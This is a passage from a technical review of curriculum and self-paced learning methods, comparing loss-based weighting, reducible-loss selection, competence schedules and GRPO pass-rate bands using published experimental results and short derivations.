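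This may explain a disappointing result in a larger experiment by Meng and colleagues. They trained detectors for 239 categories of YouTube videos. A program had labeled the videos by searching their titles and descriptions for the category names. They scored the detectors by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 here and is higher when relevant videos are ranked first. Ordinary training scored 46.9 and plain self-paced learning only 41.4, even though the cap should help with labels this noisy. The top five results were slightly more accurate with self-paced learning (79.3% against 78.2%). A model that had learned the typical videos well and missed the unusual ones would produce this pattern, but Meng and colleagues didn't check which videos it missed.

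### Softer weights

The simplest fix is to replace the binary weight with one that falls gradually as the loss rises. The table lists several schemes that Meng and colleagues analyzed, with the weights each scheme assigns to two losses when $\lambda$ and the extra parameters $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ all equal 1.

| Scheme | Weight of an example with loss $\ell$ | Loss 0.5 | Loss 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
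| Hard (2010) | 1 below $\lambda$, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Linear | $1-\ell/\lambda$ below $\lambda$, otherwise 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Mixture | 1 up to $(\lambda\gamma/(\lambda+\gamma))^2$, 0 from $\lambda^2$, and $\gamma(1/\sqrt{\ell}-1/\lambda)$ between them | 0.41 | 0 |
| Logarithmic | 1 up to $\lambda$, then $(1+\alpha\lambda)/(1+\alpha\ell)$ | 1 | 0.5 |
| Exponential | 1 up to $\lambda$, then $e^{-\alpha(\ell-\lambda)}$ | 1 | 0.14 |

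The linear and mixture schemes remove the jump at the threshold, but they still exclude a review with a loss of 3.0. The logarithmic and exponential schemes never exclude anything, so the rare and difficult reviews keep some influence and their losses can fall. The mislabeled review keeps just as much influence, because these weights also depend only on the loss. Softening the rule reduces neglect of the rare and difficult reviews but gives up some robustness to wrong labels, and it usually adds a parameter to tune.

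There is little experimental evidence on how good this trade is. Meng and colleagues derived the logarithmic and exponential schemes from penalties known in statistics, but used the hard rule in their video experiment. Jiang and colleagues used mixture weights in a 2015 video-search experiment, but they also added prior knowledge, so the result doesn't show how much the weights contributed.

### Spreading the choices over groups

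A group that starts with a higher loss needs some advantage to get in at all. *Self-Paced Learning with Diversity* provides one by first dividing the examples into groups, either known ones or clusters of similar examples, then choosing the switches to minimize

$$\sum_i v_i\ell_i-\lambda\sum_i v_i-\gamma\sum_{j}\sqrt{\sum_{i\in\text{group }j}v_i^2}.$$

If the program selects $k$ examples from a group, the square root for that group is $\sqrt k$. The first selection from a group adds 1 to it, the second only 0.41 and the third 0.32. Four examples from four groups thus earn a bonus of $4\gamma$, and four from the same group only $2\gamma$. The extra bonus for the $k$-th selection is $\gamma(\sqrt k-\sqrt{k-1})$, so the $k$-th easiest example in a group enters if

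$$\ell<\lambda+\frac{\gamma}{\sqrt k+\sqrt{k-1}}.$$

With $\lambda=1$ and $\gamma=2.5$, a group's easiest example enters if its loss is below 3.5, the second if below 2.04, and the fourth if below 1.67. The opera review enters if it is the easiest in a small group of its own. The ironic review belongs to a large group with many easier members, so it enters later. "Lacks depth" also enters later if the clustering puts it with ordinary short reviews, but if it lands in a cluster of its own, it enters as easily as the opera review.

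Jiang and colleagues compared the two selection rules on three video datasets. The hardest task was to detect 20 kinds of events, with only 10 positive training examples of each. Averaged over 10 runs, mean average precision was 8.3 for ordinary training, 8.6 for the 2010 rule and 9.8 for the version with diversity. They emphasize the best runs, where the gap between the two rules was wider (9.6 against 12.1), but the averages are the fairer comparison. On scenes from Hollywood films, the scores were 58.2 for ordinary training, 63.7 for the 2010 rule and 66.7 for the version with diversity.

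The method needs meaningful groups and a second pace parameter. Changing the number of groups between 32 and 256 made little difference in these experiments, but Jiang and colleagues expect no benefit from groups that don't reflect real differences in the data. Too much weight on diversity also makes the method select odd examples. In one of their illustrations, with $\lambda$ set to zero, the program selects a video of a bear climbing a rock as an example of rock climbing.

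### Adding a teacher's knowledge

Often a person knows something about the data that the losses don't show, such as which source of labels is unreliable. *Self-Paced Curriculum Learning* adds such knowledge as a constraint on the weights:

$$\min_{w,\;v\in[0,1]^n}\ \sum_i v_i\ell_i+f(v;\lambda)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i a_iv_i\le c.$$

Here $f$ sets the pace, and the 2010 rule uses $f = -\lambda\sum_i v_i$. The teacher assigns a low $a_i$ to examples that should come early and a high one to suspicious examples. The program then selects examples, with $c$ limiting the total of their $a_i$.

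Suppose the teacher distrusts the annotator who labeled "Lacks depth", so that review counts as 50 toward a budget of 2, while the other two count as 1 each. Only these three reviews compete for the budget. When the threshold reaches 3.5, including any of them would lower the objective by 0.5, so the program selects the rare and difficult reviews, which use the whole budget and leave out the mislabeled one. With a threshold of 1, however, it selects none of them, because each would raise the objective and the budget cannot force a review to be included.

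In the matrix experiment, this constraint reduced the error from 0.26 to 0.07. That is close to a best case, because Jiang and colleagues had added the errors themselves and set the constraint's coefficients according to which entries they had corrupted. Their video-search task was more realistic. It had no labeled examples, and the constraint encoded which image and sound features were more reliable. Mean average precision was 10.1 with a fixed curriculum, 10.8 with self-paced learning and 12.9 with the two combined. On a second test set, the scores were 7.3, 8.6 and 9.2.

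The YouTube experiment by Meng and colleagues isolates the effect of prior knowledge better, since both self-paced versions used the hard rule. They grouped videos by their text descriptions and favored groups close to the center of the category. This raised the score from 41.4 to 53.3, well above the 46.9 of ordinary training. But the same preference would also place a rare, correctly labeled video late in the training order, so the result is stronger evidence about noisy labels than about rare groups. The approach also requires the teacher's prior knowledge to be correct. Jiang and colleagues found that in some problems it needs a validation set resembling the test data to tune its parameters, and with a constraint the program generally has to find the weights numerically instead of by a simple formula.

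### Subtracting a reference model's loss

Some of an example's loss will disappear with more training, and some won't. Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable, Worth Learning, and Not Yet Learnt*, estimate the two parts with a reference model, which they train on held-out data that the main model does not use. They call the difference between the two models' losses the reducible loss:

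$$\underbrace{L(y\mid x;\mathcal D_t)}_{\text{current model}}-\underbrace{L(y\mid x;\mathcal D_{\text{ho}})}_{\text{reference model}}.$$

$\mathcal D_t$ is the data that the current model has trained on so far, and $\mathcal D_{\text{ho}}$ is the held-out data. At each step, the program draws a large random batch and trains on the examples with the highest reducible loss, which in most of the experiments meant the top 10%. For the three reviews, the losses might look like this:

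| Review | Current loss | Reference loss | Reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabeled | 3.0 | 3.2 | −0.2 |
| Difficult | 3.0 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| Rare | 3.0 | 2.7 | 0.3 |

The reference model has learned from other reviews that "Lacks depth" is a complaint, so it also assigns the recorded label a low probability. It was trained on enough irony to classify the ironic review correctly, which shows that the current model can learn to do so too. An example that the current model has already learned also scores low because its loss is already small, but the 2010 rule would keep including it.

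The formula follows from a more direct goal, which is to choose the example that would most improve predictions on the held-out data. Training on every candidate to find out would be far too expensive, but Bayes' rule turns the question around:

$$\log p(y_{\text{ho}}\mid x_{\text{ho}};\mathcal D_t,(x,y))=\log p(y_{\text{ho}}\mid x_{\text{ho}};\mathcal D_t)+\log p(y\mid x;\mathcal D_t,\mathcal D_{\text{ho}})-\log p(y\mid x;\mathcal D_t).$$

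The first term on the right is the same for every candidate. The other two equal the current model's loss on the candidate minus the loss of a model trained on both datasets. An example therefore helps predict the held-out answers to the extent that they help predict it. To save computation, Mindermann and colleagues train the reference model only once, on the held-out data alone, and make it small. These shortcuts changed the ranking considerably (its rank correlation with a near-exact version fell to 0.51 in their test), but the selected examples were still useful.

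On an image dataset with 10% wrong labels, choosing the examples with the highest loss gave a final accuracy of 28%, compared with 85% for random selection and 91% for selection by reducible loss. The largest test used Clothing-1M, a collection of over a million clothing photographs with unreliable labels from the web. Selection by reducible loss took 2 epochs to match the best accuracy that random selection reached in 50, and finished at 72% instead of 70%. The reference model was only 62% accurate. Using its loss alone, by always choosing the examples where it was lowest, gave a final accuracy of 48%.

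*No Train No Gain* (2023) lists three computations that the method adds: training the reference model, running it once over the whole training set, and computing the current model's loss on many candidates that it won't train on. Several training runs can share the first two. On Clothing-1M, random selection needed 2.7 times as much computation as the method to reach the same accuracy, even with the reference model included. Repeated labeling errors are harder to deal with, because if the held-out data contain the same mistakes as the training data, the reference model learns them and the wrong labels look learnable.

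In the table, the rare review scores almost as low as the mislabeled one because the held-out data contain few reviews like it. This is partly deliberate, because the method is designed to improve average performance on the held-out data, and a rare kind of example contributes little to that average. When Mindermann and colleagues made some image classes much rarer than others, their method selected somewhat fewer examples from the rare classes than random selection did. They warn that this could affect performance on data about minority groups, and suggest training the reference model on a more balanced set.

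*REDUCR* (Bankes, Bogunovic and colleagues, 2023) measured how much this matters. On Clothing-1M, reducible loss raised average accuracy from 69.6% to 71.1% compared with random selection, but accuracy on the worst class fell from 39.2% to 27.8%. On the paper's five other datasets, it improved worst-class accuracy as well. REDUCR's own method trains a separate reference model for each class and gives more weight to classes on which the current model does badly. It raised worst-class accuracy on Clothing-1M to 53.9% and the average to 72.7%. However, the method needs more computation as the number of classes grows, and ordinary training text for language models isn't divided into classes.

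### Reducible loss for language models

Developers of language models usually call the same difference excess loss, and some apply it to individual tokens. The best-known method, RHO-1 (2024), grew out of the observation that token losses change in different ways when a trained model continues training. According to *ssToken* (2025), some losses start high and fall, some stay low, some stay high and some rise. RHO-1 ranks tokens by their excess loss and trains only on the highest-ranked share. The other tokens stay in the text as context but don't contribute to the loss. *Loss-Guided Pretraining Data Selection for Time-Series Foundation Models* (2026) describes another method, DoReMi, which uses excess loss to decide how much text to take from each source.

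RHO-1's reference model was trained further on a high-quality, task-related dataset, whereas Mindermann and colleagues drew their held-out data from the same distribution as the training data. In RHO-1, excess loss therefore also measures how much a token resembles the text in that dataset. A correct but unusual token can score low because the dataset contains nothing like it.

*BLADE* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested RHO-1 and a new variant on models with 1.1 to 13 billion parameters. Each method selected 60% of the tokens to train on from 5 billion tokens of mathematical web text. The scores are average accuracy on nine benchmarks, mostly in mathematics.

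| Model | All 5 billion tokens | RHO-1 | BLADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama, 1.1 billion parameters | 16.7 | 25.7 | 29.7 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 33.8 | 41.1 | 43.8 |
| Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | 43.7 | 52.5 | 54.4 |

Selection clearly helped at all three sizes, although training took longer. For the smallest model, it took 37% longer with RHO-1 and 57% longer with BLADE than with all the text. Part of the gain probably came from selecting text that resembled the tests, since the curated data were collections of mathematics problems with solutions. The differences were much smaller in a second experiment with broader data and general benchmarks, where the smallest model scored 49.7 with all the text, 50.7 with RHO-1 and 51.9 with BLADE.

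Keeping the reference model fixed also caused a problem in the experiments. As the current model improved, it caught up with the reference. Within 3,000 steps, most of RHO-1's scores had shifted toward zero or below, and they no longer distinguished well between useful and useless tokens. BLADE therefore copies the current model every 1,000 steps, trains the copy briefly on the curated data and the selected text, and uses it as the new reference. Accuracy was about the same for replacement intervals between 500 and 2,000 steps.

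## Competence that changes: fixed curricula and model-driven selection compared

A rule for ordering examples can go out of date, as BLADE's reference model can, because a task that suits a model early in training may be trivial for it later. Competence is what the current model can do, estimated by its pass rate on a single problem or its accuracy on a set of problems.

Developers can fix the order of training examples without regard to the model's competence, plan the order around an assumed schedule of growth in competence, or measure competence repeatedly and choose examples to match. Only the last method is self-paced. It also takes extra computation, which is justified only if it gives better results than an order planned in advance.

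### Assuming that competence grows on schedule

Platanios, Stretcu and colleagues (2019), in *Competence-based Curriculum Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, trained translation models on a pool of sentences that grew over time. They defined competence, $c(t)$, as the share of the training data that the model may use at step $t$. Their program works as follows:

1. Score every sentence for difficulty, either by its length or by the rarity of its words. The rarity score adds up the negative logarithms of the words' frequencies, so long sentences score high too.
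2. Rank the sentences from easiest to hardest, on a scale from 0 to 1.
3. At each step, compute $c(t)$ and draw a random batch from the sentences ranked at or below it.

The simplest schedule adds the same number of sentences at every step. But as the pool grows, each sentence in it comes up less often, so the model gets less practice on the newest ones. Platanios and colleagues therefore slowed the additions in proportion to the size of the pool:

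$$\frac{dc}{dt}=\frac{P}{c},$$

where $P$ is a constant. If competence starts at $c_0$, reaches 1 at step $T$ and stays there, the solution up to step $T$ is

$$c(t)=\sqrt{c_0^2+(1-c_0^2)\,t/T}.$$

They set $c_0$ to 0.01, so training began with the easiest 1% of the sentences. With $T$ at 20,000, the model had access to 10% of the data by step 200, half by step 5,000 and all of it by step 20,000. A linear schedule would have given it only 26% by step 5,000.

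Despite its name, competence in this formula depends only on the step number and on $T$, not on how well the model in training is doing. Platanios and colleagues chose $T$ by first training a model without a curriculum and counting the steps it took to reach about 90% of its final score. The method is therefore still a fixed curriculum, with its pace set from an earlier run. The researchers suggested using the loss or results on held-out data instead, but left that to future work.

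The schedule worked well for transformers, the type of network behind current language models. With word rarity as the measure of difficulty, they matched the baseline on three language pairs in 31% to 55% of the usual training time. Final quality also improved, although some of the gain could be had from a standard learning-rate schedule, which starts with small parameter updates and gradually enlarges them. On English to Vietnamese, the curriculum raised the BLEU score, which measures overlap with reference translations on a scale from 0 to 100, from 28.06 to 29.81, while the learning-rate schedule alone reached 29.77. On English to German, where the curriculum ran together with such a schedule, it still raised the score from 27.95 to 30.16. Recurrent networks, an older type, gained only 0.09 points on that pair.

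Later translation methods estimated competence from the model itself. *Dynamic Curriculum Learning for Low-Resource Neural Machine Translation* (2020) estimates it at each phase from performance on a development set (examples kept out of training), because a model with little training data improves slowly at first and a preset curve can overestimate its competence. *Norm-Based Curriculum Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (2020) uses the norm (overall size) of some of the model's parameters. On a large Chinese-to-English dataset, that method trained 3.33 times as fast as the baseline, compared with 2.50 times for the scheduled version. But it also changed the difficulty score and sentence weights, so this comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of measuring competence.

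### Easy for the final model, hard for the current one

Starting with easy examples and starting with hard ones have both worked, even though they seem like opposite strategies. Weinshall, Cohen and Amir (2018), in *Curriculum Learning by Transfer Learning*, partly explained this by distinguishing examples that have a high loss under the best possible model from those that have a high loss under the current one.

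The earlier model with one number, $w$, illustrates the difference. Its loss on a data point $x$ is $(x-w)^2$. Suppose $w$ is currently 10, the best value for the whole dataset is 0, and each update moves $w$ a fifth of the way toward the chosen point.

| Data point | Loss at the best $w$ | Loss at the current $w$ | $w$ after the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 25 | 9 |
| −5 | 25 | 225 | 7 |
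| 40 | 1,600 | 900 | 16 |
| −40 | 1,600 | 2,500 | 0 |

The points 5 and −5 are equally easy for the best model, but −5 has the higher current loss and moves $w$ further in the right direction. The points 40 and −40 are hard even for the best model. Training on −40 happens to move $w$ exactly to its best value, while training on 40 pushes it away to 16. Picking one of these two at random increases the squared distance from the best value from 100 to 128 on average, while picking at random between 5 and −5 reduces it to 65.

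In this example, the expected reduction in squared distance is

$$4\eta(1-\eta)\lambda^2-4\eta^2\Psi^2,$$

where $\lambda$ is the current distance from the best value (10), $\Psi^2$ is the loss under the best model and $\eta$ is the step size (0.1). The formula gives $36-1=35$ for the easy pair and $36-64=-28$ for the hard one. Weinshall and colleagues proved the general version for linear regression, where the expected progress of an update falls as the example's loss under the best model rises. (Their abstract states this result backwards.) Among examples with the same loss under the best model, they also proved that a higher current loss means faster progress.

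So "easy first" and "hard first" are both good advice if easy means a low loss under the final model and hard means a high loss under the current one. The reducible loss of Mindermann and colleagues combines the two by subtracting a reference model's loss from the current model's. High current loss alone is an unreliable guide because, close to the best parameters, the current and final losses nearly coincide, so the examples that still have high losses are mostly ones that no model of that kind can fit. Weinshall's group proved that choosing examples with higher current loss slows training in this region.

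The proofs assume squared loss, a model that is linear in its parameters, and labels that are equally likely to fall above or below the best prediction, by an amount that doesn't depend on the input. The result about current loss also requires very small steps and a technical condition on how the data are distributed. The results concern only the speed of training, because linear regression has a single minimum and the order of the examples can't change where training ends.

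In practice, nobody has the final model at the start of training, so for their experiments on image classifiers, Weinshall and colleagues estimated final difficulty with a larger network already trained on other images. When they taught a network with 1.2 million parameters to tell apart five kinds of small mammal, showing it the easy images first sped up learning in the early epochs but led to the same final accuracy. With a network of only 4,557 parameters, it also raised final accuracy. At the start of training, updates computed from the easiest images were much closer in direction to the full-dataset update than those from the hardest images, but this difference had disappeared by epoch 20.

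### 1,495 problems, measured 14 times

In reinforcement learning, the program already generates several rollouts per problem, which give a rough estimate of the problem's current difficulty without extra computation. Li, Chen and Lu (2026), in *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far*, used such estimates to compare a fixed order with selection by the current model. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, an open model with 1.5 billion parameters, on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and updated only a small set of added parameters.

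First, 1,495 of the 7,473 training problems were tracked through an ordinary training run, with 32 rollouts sampled per problem at each of 14 checkpoints. The average pass rate rose from 0.66 to 0.80, but the pass rates of 53% of the problems reversed direction at least once, counting only changes of at least 0.125 between checkpoints.

The 53% figure depends heavily on its cutoff of 0.125. With a cutoff of 0.0625, 87% of the problems reversed, and with 0.25 only 5% did. The figure also probably overstates how much the model's ability fluctuated, because sampling noise alone can produce differences as large as the cutoff. If a problem's true pass rate stays at 0.5, the difference between two estimates from 32 rollouts each has a standard deviation of about 0.125.

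The ranking of the problems was much more stable, with a rank correlation of 0.81 between the initial and final pass rates. But of the 270 problems that began in the medium band, with pass rates from 0.375 to 0.625, only 56 (21%) were still there at the end, and another 104 had moved in. Some of this turnover was noise, since 41% of the original group had left after just 100 of the 7,473 steps, but the rise in the average pass rate shows that much of it was real.

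A fixed order relies on estimates that go out of date. For one set of runs, Li and colleagues sorted all the problems from easy to hard by initial pass rate. At several points, they remeasured the pass rates for the next 500 problems.

| Training step | Average pass rate before training | Average pass rate when due |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| 2,500 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| 3,500 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
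| 4,500 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| 5,500 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| 6,500 | 0.14 | 0.15 |

The gap was largest at step 5,500, when problems the model had originally solved 40% of the time had become medium difficulty. At step 1,000 the estimates were accurate, but the problems were so easy that all eight rollouts in most groups would have been correct, giving GRPO little training signal.

### Fixed order, constant band or harder stages

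Two other sets of runs used the current model to select problems. The program sampled eight rollouts per problem and trained on the problem only if the number of correct answers fell inside the active band. In the always-medium runs, the band stayed at three to five correct, the range where GRPO gets its strongest signal. In the staged runs, it began at five to seven correct and moved down one answer at a time until it reached one to three.

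For each stage, the researchers held out a separate set of 128 test problems from the training data. The program checked accuracy on them every 50 updates. When two checks in a row showed no real improvement, it went back to the best checkpoint and moved on to the harder band.

The model solved 61.4% of the GSM8K test problems before training. The table shows its accuracy afterward, in percent, for three runs of each method with different random seeds.

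| Method | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 64.6 | 64.1 | 64.6 | 64.4 |
| Fixed order, easy to hard | 65.4 | 65.0 | 65.4 | 65.2 |
| Always medium | 64.6 | 64.2 | 64.7 | 64.5 |
| Staged, best checkpoint at two to four correct | 65.6 | 65.4 | 66.8 | 65.9 |
| Staged, after 100 updates at one to three correct | 63.5 | 64.0 | 64.6 | 64.1 |

The staged runs did best. The fixed order came second, ahead of the always-medium runs, which did no better than ordinary training even though constantly re-measuring every problem kept them supplied with suitable ones. In this experiment, increasing the difficulty over time seems to have mattered more than keeping the estimates current. The tracking data suggest that stale estimates did little harm to the fixed order because an easy-to-hard order uses only the ranking of the problems, which changed slowly. A medium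 band depends on the pass rates themselves, so a list of medium problems drawn up before training would soon have been mostly wrong.

The differences are small, however. The staged runs beat the fixed order by an average of 0.7 percentage points, or about nine of the 1,319 test problems. In the first run, the difference was only three problems. The study covers one small model, one dataset and three seeds.

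The comparison was also uneven. Li and colleagues report the best test score at any point in the run for ordinary training, the fixed order, and the always-medium runs, which makes these methods look better than they would in practice. They chose the staged checkpoints without looking at the test set, so this difference in selection probably understates the staged method's advantage. But the staged program returned to its best checkpoint after every stage, and the always-medium program never did. The staged runs also had a smaller pool of 6,833 problems, because 640 were used to monitor progress. Li and colleagues therefore describe the results as comparisons of whole procedures, not of difficulty alone.

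The researchers interpret the drop in the last row as a sign that the problems had become too hard. They may be right, but longer training could also have caused the drop. In the first run, accuracy on the monitoring problems for the two-to-four band had already fallen from 64.4% to 55.2% when the program trained for another 100 updates within that band. Something similar happened in the third run. In the first run, the always-medium model also lost 2.4 points on the test set within 100 updates of its best score, without any change in difficulty. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would have needed a test score from a run that stayed in the two-to-four band for the same length of time.

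### Does order matter in pretraining?

Difficulty matters especially in GRPO, because the model learns nothing about correctness from a group of responses that all get the same reward. Next-token training gets some signal from every example, so it is less obvious that the order of examples should matter.

Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2020), in *When Do Curricula Work?*, trained more than 25,000 image classifiers to test whether ordering examples by difficulty helps. They combined 180 schedules for enlarging the training set with three orders: easy first, hard first and random. With ordinary training times and clean labels, none of the orders did significantly better than standard training. Many schedules beat the average standard run, but the best of 180 attempts will usually look good by luck alone. The advantage disappeared when the researchers gave standard training the same number of attempts.

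One possible reason is that networks tend to learn examples in a certain order even without a curriculum. Wu and colleagues found that networks of similar design learned the images in much the same order even when the images came in random order. Showing the easy ones first did little to change the order in which the networks learned them.

Easy-first training did help when the number of steps was cut from 17,600 to 1,760 or 352, or when many images had wrong labels. With 20% or 60% wrong labels, the best schedules never used the mislabeled images, so the benefit in those cases came from leaving out bad data, not from the order. The study also used difficulty scores computed before training, so it did not test self-paced methods. Still, it gave a reason to expect more from curricula in language-model pretraining, where the data are noisy and the model often sees each text only once.

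Results since then have been mixed. Zhang, Mohamed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Random Sampling*, pretrained over 200 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. Their cleanest test used one set of 10 billion tokens, either shuffled or sorted by one of six measures of difficulty. Sorting by five of the six measures put a 0.5-billion-parameter model ahead for roughly the first 4 billion tokens, but most of the lead had disappeared by the end. The best measure, vocabulary diversity, led to a peak accuracy 1.8% above the baseline and needed 17.9% fewer steps. Sorting by how badly another language model predicted each text helped early but hurt later, possibly because the texts left for the end were noisy as well as difficult.

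Zhang and colleagues found a longer-lasting gain, of up to 3.5%, when they used a curriculum only as a warm-up before random training. In another test, they repeated the progression from easy to hard ten times, and only two of the six measures consistently beat the baseline. These figures need some caution because the researchers tried many combinations and trained only one model for each in these tests, which is when picking the best result is most misleading. Some schedules also drew more text from the easy or the hard groups, so they changed the mix of data as well as its order.

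Elgaar and Amiri (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, trained for much longer and used the same text samples in every order. Their models had 14 million to 1 billion parameters and were trained on 300 billion tokens. They sorted the samples by the age at which people typically learn the words, by word frequency or by the variety of verbs. These scores correlated fairly well with the samples' losses under trained models (0.62 to 0.76), so they roughly tracked difficulty for the final model.

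Sorting made training more stable in the small models. With a random order, models of up to 160 million parameters deteriorated late in training, when a few directions came to dominate their output layers. Sorting the text prevented this. In models of up to 70 million parameters, it also made the updates more consistent from batch to batch, as the analysis by Weinshall and colleagues would suggest. The differences had mostly disappeared at 410 million parameters, and limited tests at 1 billion showed no clear benefit. A shorter experiment would have missed the effect, since the orders gave similar results up to 60 billion tokens.

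The curricula did not make the models more accurate overall. Sorting by verb variety raised accuracy on one type of question construction by about 9 percentage points on average, but not at 410 million parameters. Sorting by word frequency lowered accuracy on superlative quantifiers, such as "at most", by about 14 points. Sorting also changed when each data source appeared in training. For example, the word-frequency order put more computer code early and more general web text late. Elgaar and Amiri therefore can't say whether difficulty or subject matter caused the differences.

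The most favorable results come from training on limited data. *Influence-driven Curriculum Learning for Pre-training on Limited Data* (2025) orders examples by their estimated influence on the model. Across several curricula and datasets, the largest gains over random order were 12.42 percentage points for RoBERTa, a model that learns to fill in missing words, and 4.62 points for a Llama model. More influential examples tended to be easier, but the paper suggests that the success may have more to do with training dynamics than with any resemblance to how people learn.

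The evidence that order alone helps large-scale pretraining is therefore weak, and almost all of it comes from orders set in advance. RHO-1 and BLADE choose which tokens to train on, so their gains don't show that order alone helps.

### Order and selection in fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning is short, so a program has less time to adjust to the model, but the smaller datasets make frequent selection practical. *RAISE* (Lv, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained a small separate network to score every example at each step. The scorer receives 39 numbers, including the length and difficulty of the example, a summary of its meaning, how often the program has already used it and how far training has progressed. Only one of the 39, the model's latest result on a validation set, measures current competence.

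The scorer learns by reinforcement learning. The program fine-tunes the language model, rewards the scorer whenever a chosen batch lowers the validation loss, then starts again with the original model and the improved scorer. Lv and colleagues applied the method to Alpaca, a set of 52,000 instructions with answers. The table gives average accuracy on three benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. The runs in the three columns on the right used about 1% as many update steps as training on all the data.

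| Model | Before tuning | All data | Random 1% | Sorted by loss | RAISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 38.3 | 39.4 | 39.4 | 40.1 | 40.2 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 52.7 | 54.3 | 54.2 | 51.1 | 55.5 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion parameters | 62.2 | 63.7 | 63.9 | 64.4 | 64.8 |

RAISE scored highest every time, but training on a random 1% of Alpaca worked about as well as training on all of it, so most of the dataset added little on these benchmarks. RAISE also used validation questions that resembled the tests, so part of its gain probably came from finding instructions relevant to those questions, regardless of training order. On Tulu 3, a better dataset, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 59.7 with RAISE at 1% of the data, compared with 61.5 when trained on the full dataset. With RAISE at 5%, it scored 62.8.

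The 1% figure excludes the computation needed to train the scorer. Lv and colleagues estimate that the total is about 1.9 times the computation of ordinary full-data training, assuming 30 practice runs on 5% of the data. By the same formula, 30 runs on 1% would reduce the total to about 0.7 times. That might be worthwhile if the scorer is reused for many later runs, but it is a large overhead for a single model.

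The column for sorting by loss shows that a fixed order can be unreliable. Lv and colleagues present this baseline as a version of self-paced learning, but it is a fixed curriculum because it sorts the examples once and never updates their losses. It was a close second on two models but left the third worse than before fine-tuning.

Ding and Ye (2026), in *Understanding Curriculum Learning in Large Language Models via Cross-Difficulty Optimization Dynamics*, found similarly uneven results and proposed an explanation. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on Sudoku puzzles, synthetic mathematics problems (iGSM) and programming tasks (KodCode), and gave each schedule the same amount of training. The mixed schedule followed the easy-to-hard order but replaced half of the examples at each stage with random ones. The last column shows the results of their own adaptive method.

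| Task | Easy to hard | Mixed | Random | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 20.5% | 19.0% | 16.4% | 23.1% |
| iGSM | 35.0% | 39.0% | 35.3% | 42.8% |
| KodCode | 58.0% | 58.2% | 60.7% | 61.9% |

A strict easy-to-hard order helped with Sudoku, made almost no difference on iGSM and hurt on KodCode. Ding and Ye trace this to what happens to the easier material once training has moved on to the hardest. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of the loss on difficulty level $i$, the list of slopes that tells the program how to change each parameter. A small update on level $j$ lowers the loss on level $i$ by an amount proportional to $g_i\cdot g_j$, and an update on level $i$ itself lowers it in proportion to $g_i\cdot g_i$. They call the ratio relative transfer:

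$$\mathrm{Re}(i,j)=\frac{g_i\cdot g_j}{g_i\cdot g_i}.$$

A value of 1 means that practice on level $j$ improves level $i$ as much as direct practice would, and a negative value means it makes level $i$ worse. In Sudoku, training on the hardest puzzles kept improving performance on the easier ones, so the model could safely finish with hard puzzles alone. Transfer was much weaker in the other two tasks, and a final stage of only hard examples did little to maintain the earlier skills.

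The adaptive method estimates relative transfer during training and brings back the levels that benefit least from the current one. It beat the best fixed schedule on all three tasks, by 1.2 to 3.8 percentage points. This supports Ding and Ye's explanation, although they developed it after seeing how the fixed schedules performed on the same tasks, and the method has several thresholds to tune. The method uses relative transfer to identify problems the model needs to keep practicing, whereas pass-rate bands identify problems it is ready to learn from.

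## The competence frontier: why half-solved problems teach most

A problem is on a model's competence frontier if the model sometimes solves it and sometimes fails. Most self-paced methods in reinforcement learning look for such problems, and many aim for those the model solves about half the time. A few lines of algebra show that the way GRPO scores rollouts makes the training signal largest on these half-solved problems. The algebra doesn't show that training on them produces a better model, and experiments on that question have had mixed results.

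### Reward variance peaks at one half

Suppose the model produces $G$ rollouts on a problem, each with a reward $r_i$ of 1 or 0, and a share $\hat p$ of them are correct. In the simplest version of GRPO, a rollout's score, which researchers call its advantage, is its reward minus the group's average:

$$A_i=r_i-\hat p.$$

A correct rollout gets $1-\hat p$ and a wrong one gets $-\hat p$. The advantages in a group always add up to zero, so the natural measure of their size is the average of their squares:

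$$\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}A_i^2=\hat p(1-\hat p)^2+(1-\hat p)\hat p^2=\hat p(1-\hat p).$$

This is the variance of the group's rewards. In the sum-of-primes example, two of the eight rollouts are correct, so the advantages are 0.75 and −0.25, and their mean square is 0.1875. The variance is zero when the rollouts are all correct or all wrong.

The share $\hat p$ changes by chance from one group to the next. Averaged over many groups, the mean squared advantage is

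$$\mathbb E\big[\hat p(1-\hat p)\big]=\Big(1-\frac1G\Big)p(1-p),$$

where $p$ is the problem's true pass rate. The factor in front is the same for every problem, so the expected signal is proportional to $p(1-p)$, which is largest at $p=1/2$.

The chance of getting any signal also depends on $p$. A group of eight answers includes at least one right and one wrong with probability $1-p^8-(1-p)^8$.

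| True pass rate | Expected mean squared advantage, 8 rollouts | Chance of a mixed group, 8 rollouts | Chance of a mixed group, 16 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.219 | 99% | over 99% |
| 0.25 or 0.75 | 0.164 | 90% | 99% |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 0.079 | 57% | 81% |
| 0.01 or 0.99 | 0.009 | 8% | 15% |

The version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* also divides each advantage by the group's standard deviation, which is $\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)}$. This makes the mean squared advantage 1 in every mixed group. For example, if only one rollout of eight is correct, it gets +2.65 and the other seven get −0.38 each, so the squares still average 1. Problems with pass rates near 0.5 still give more signal on average, but only because their groups are more often mixed. With eight rollouts, a problem with a pass rate of 0.25 carries 91% of the signal of a half-solved one, compared with 75% without the division.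 With 16 rollouts, the two are nearly equal.

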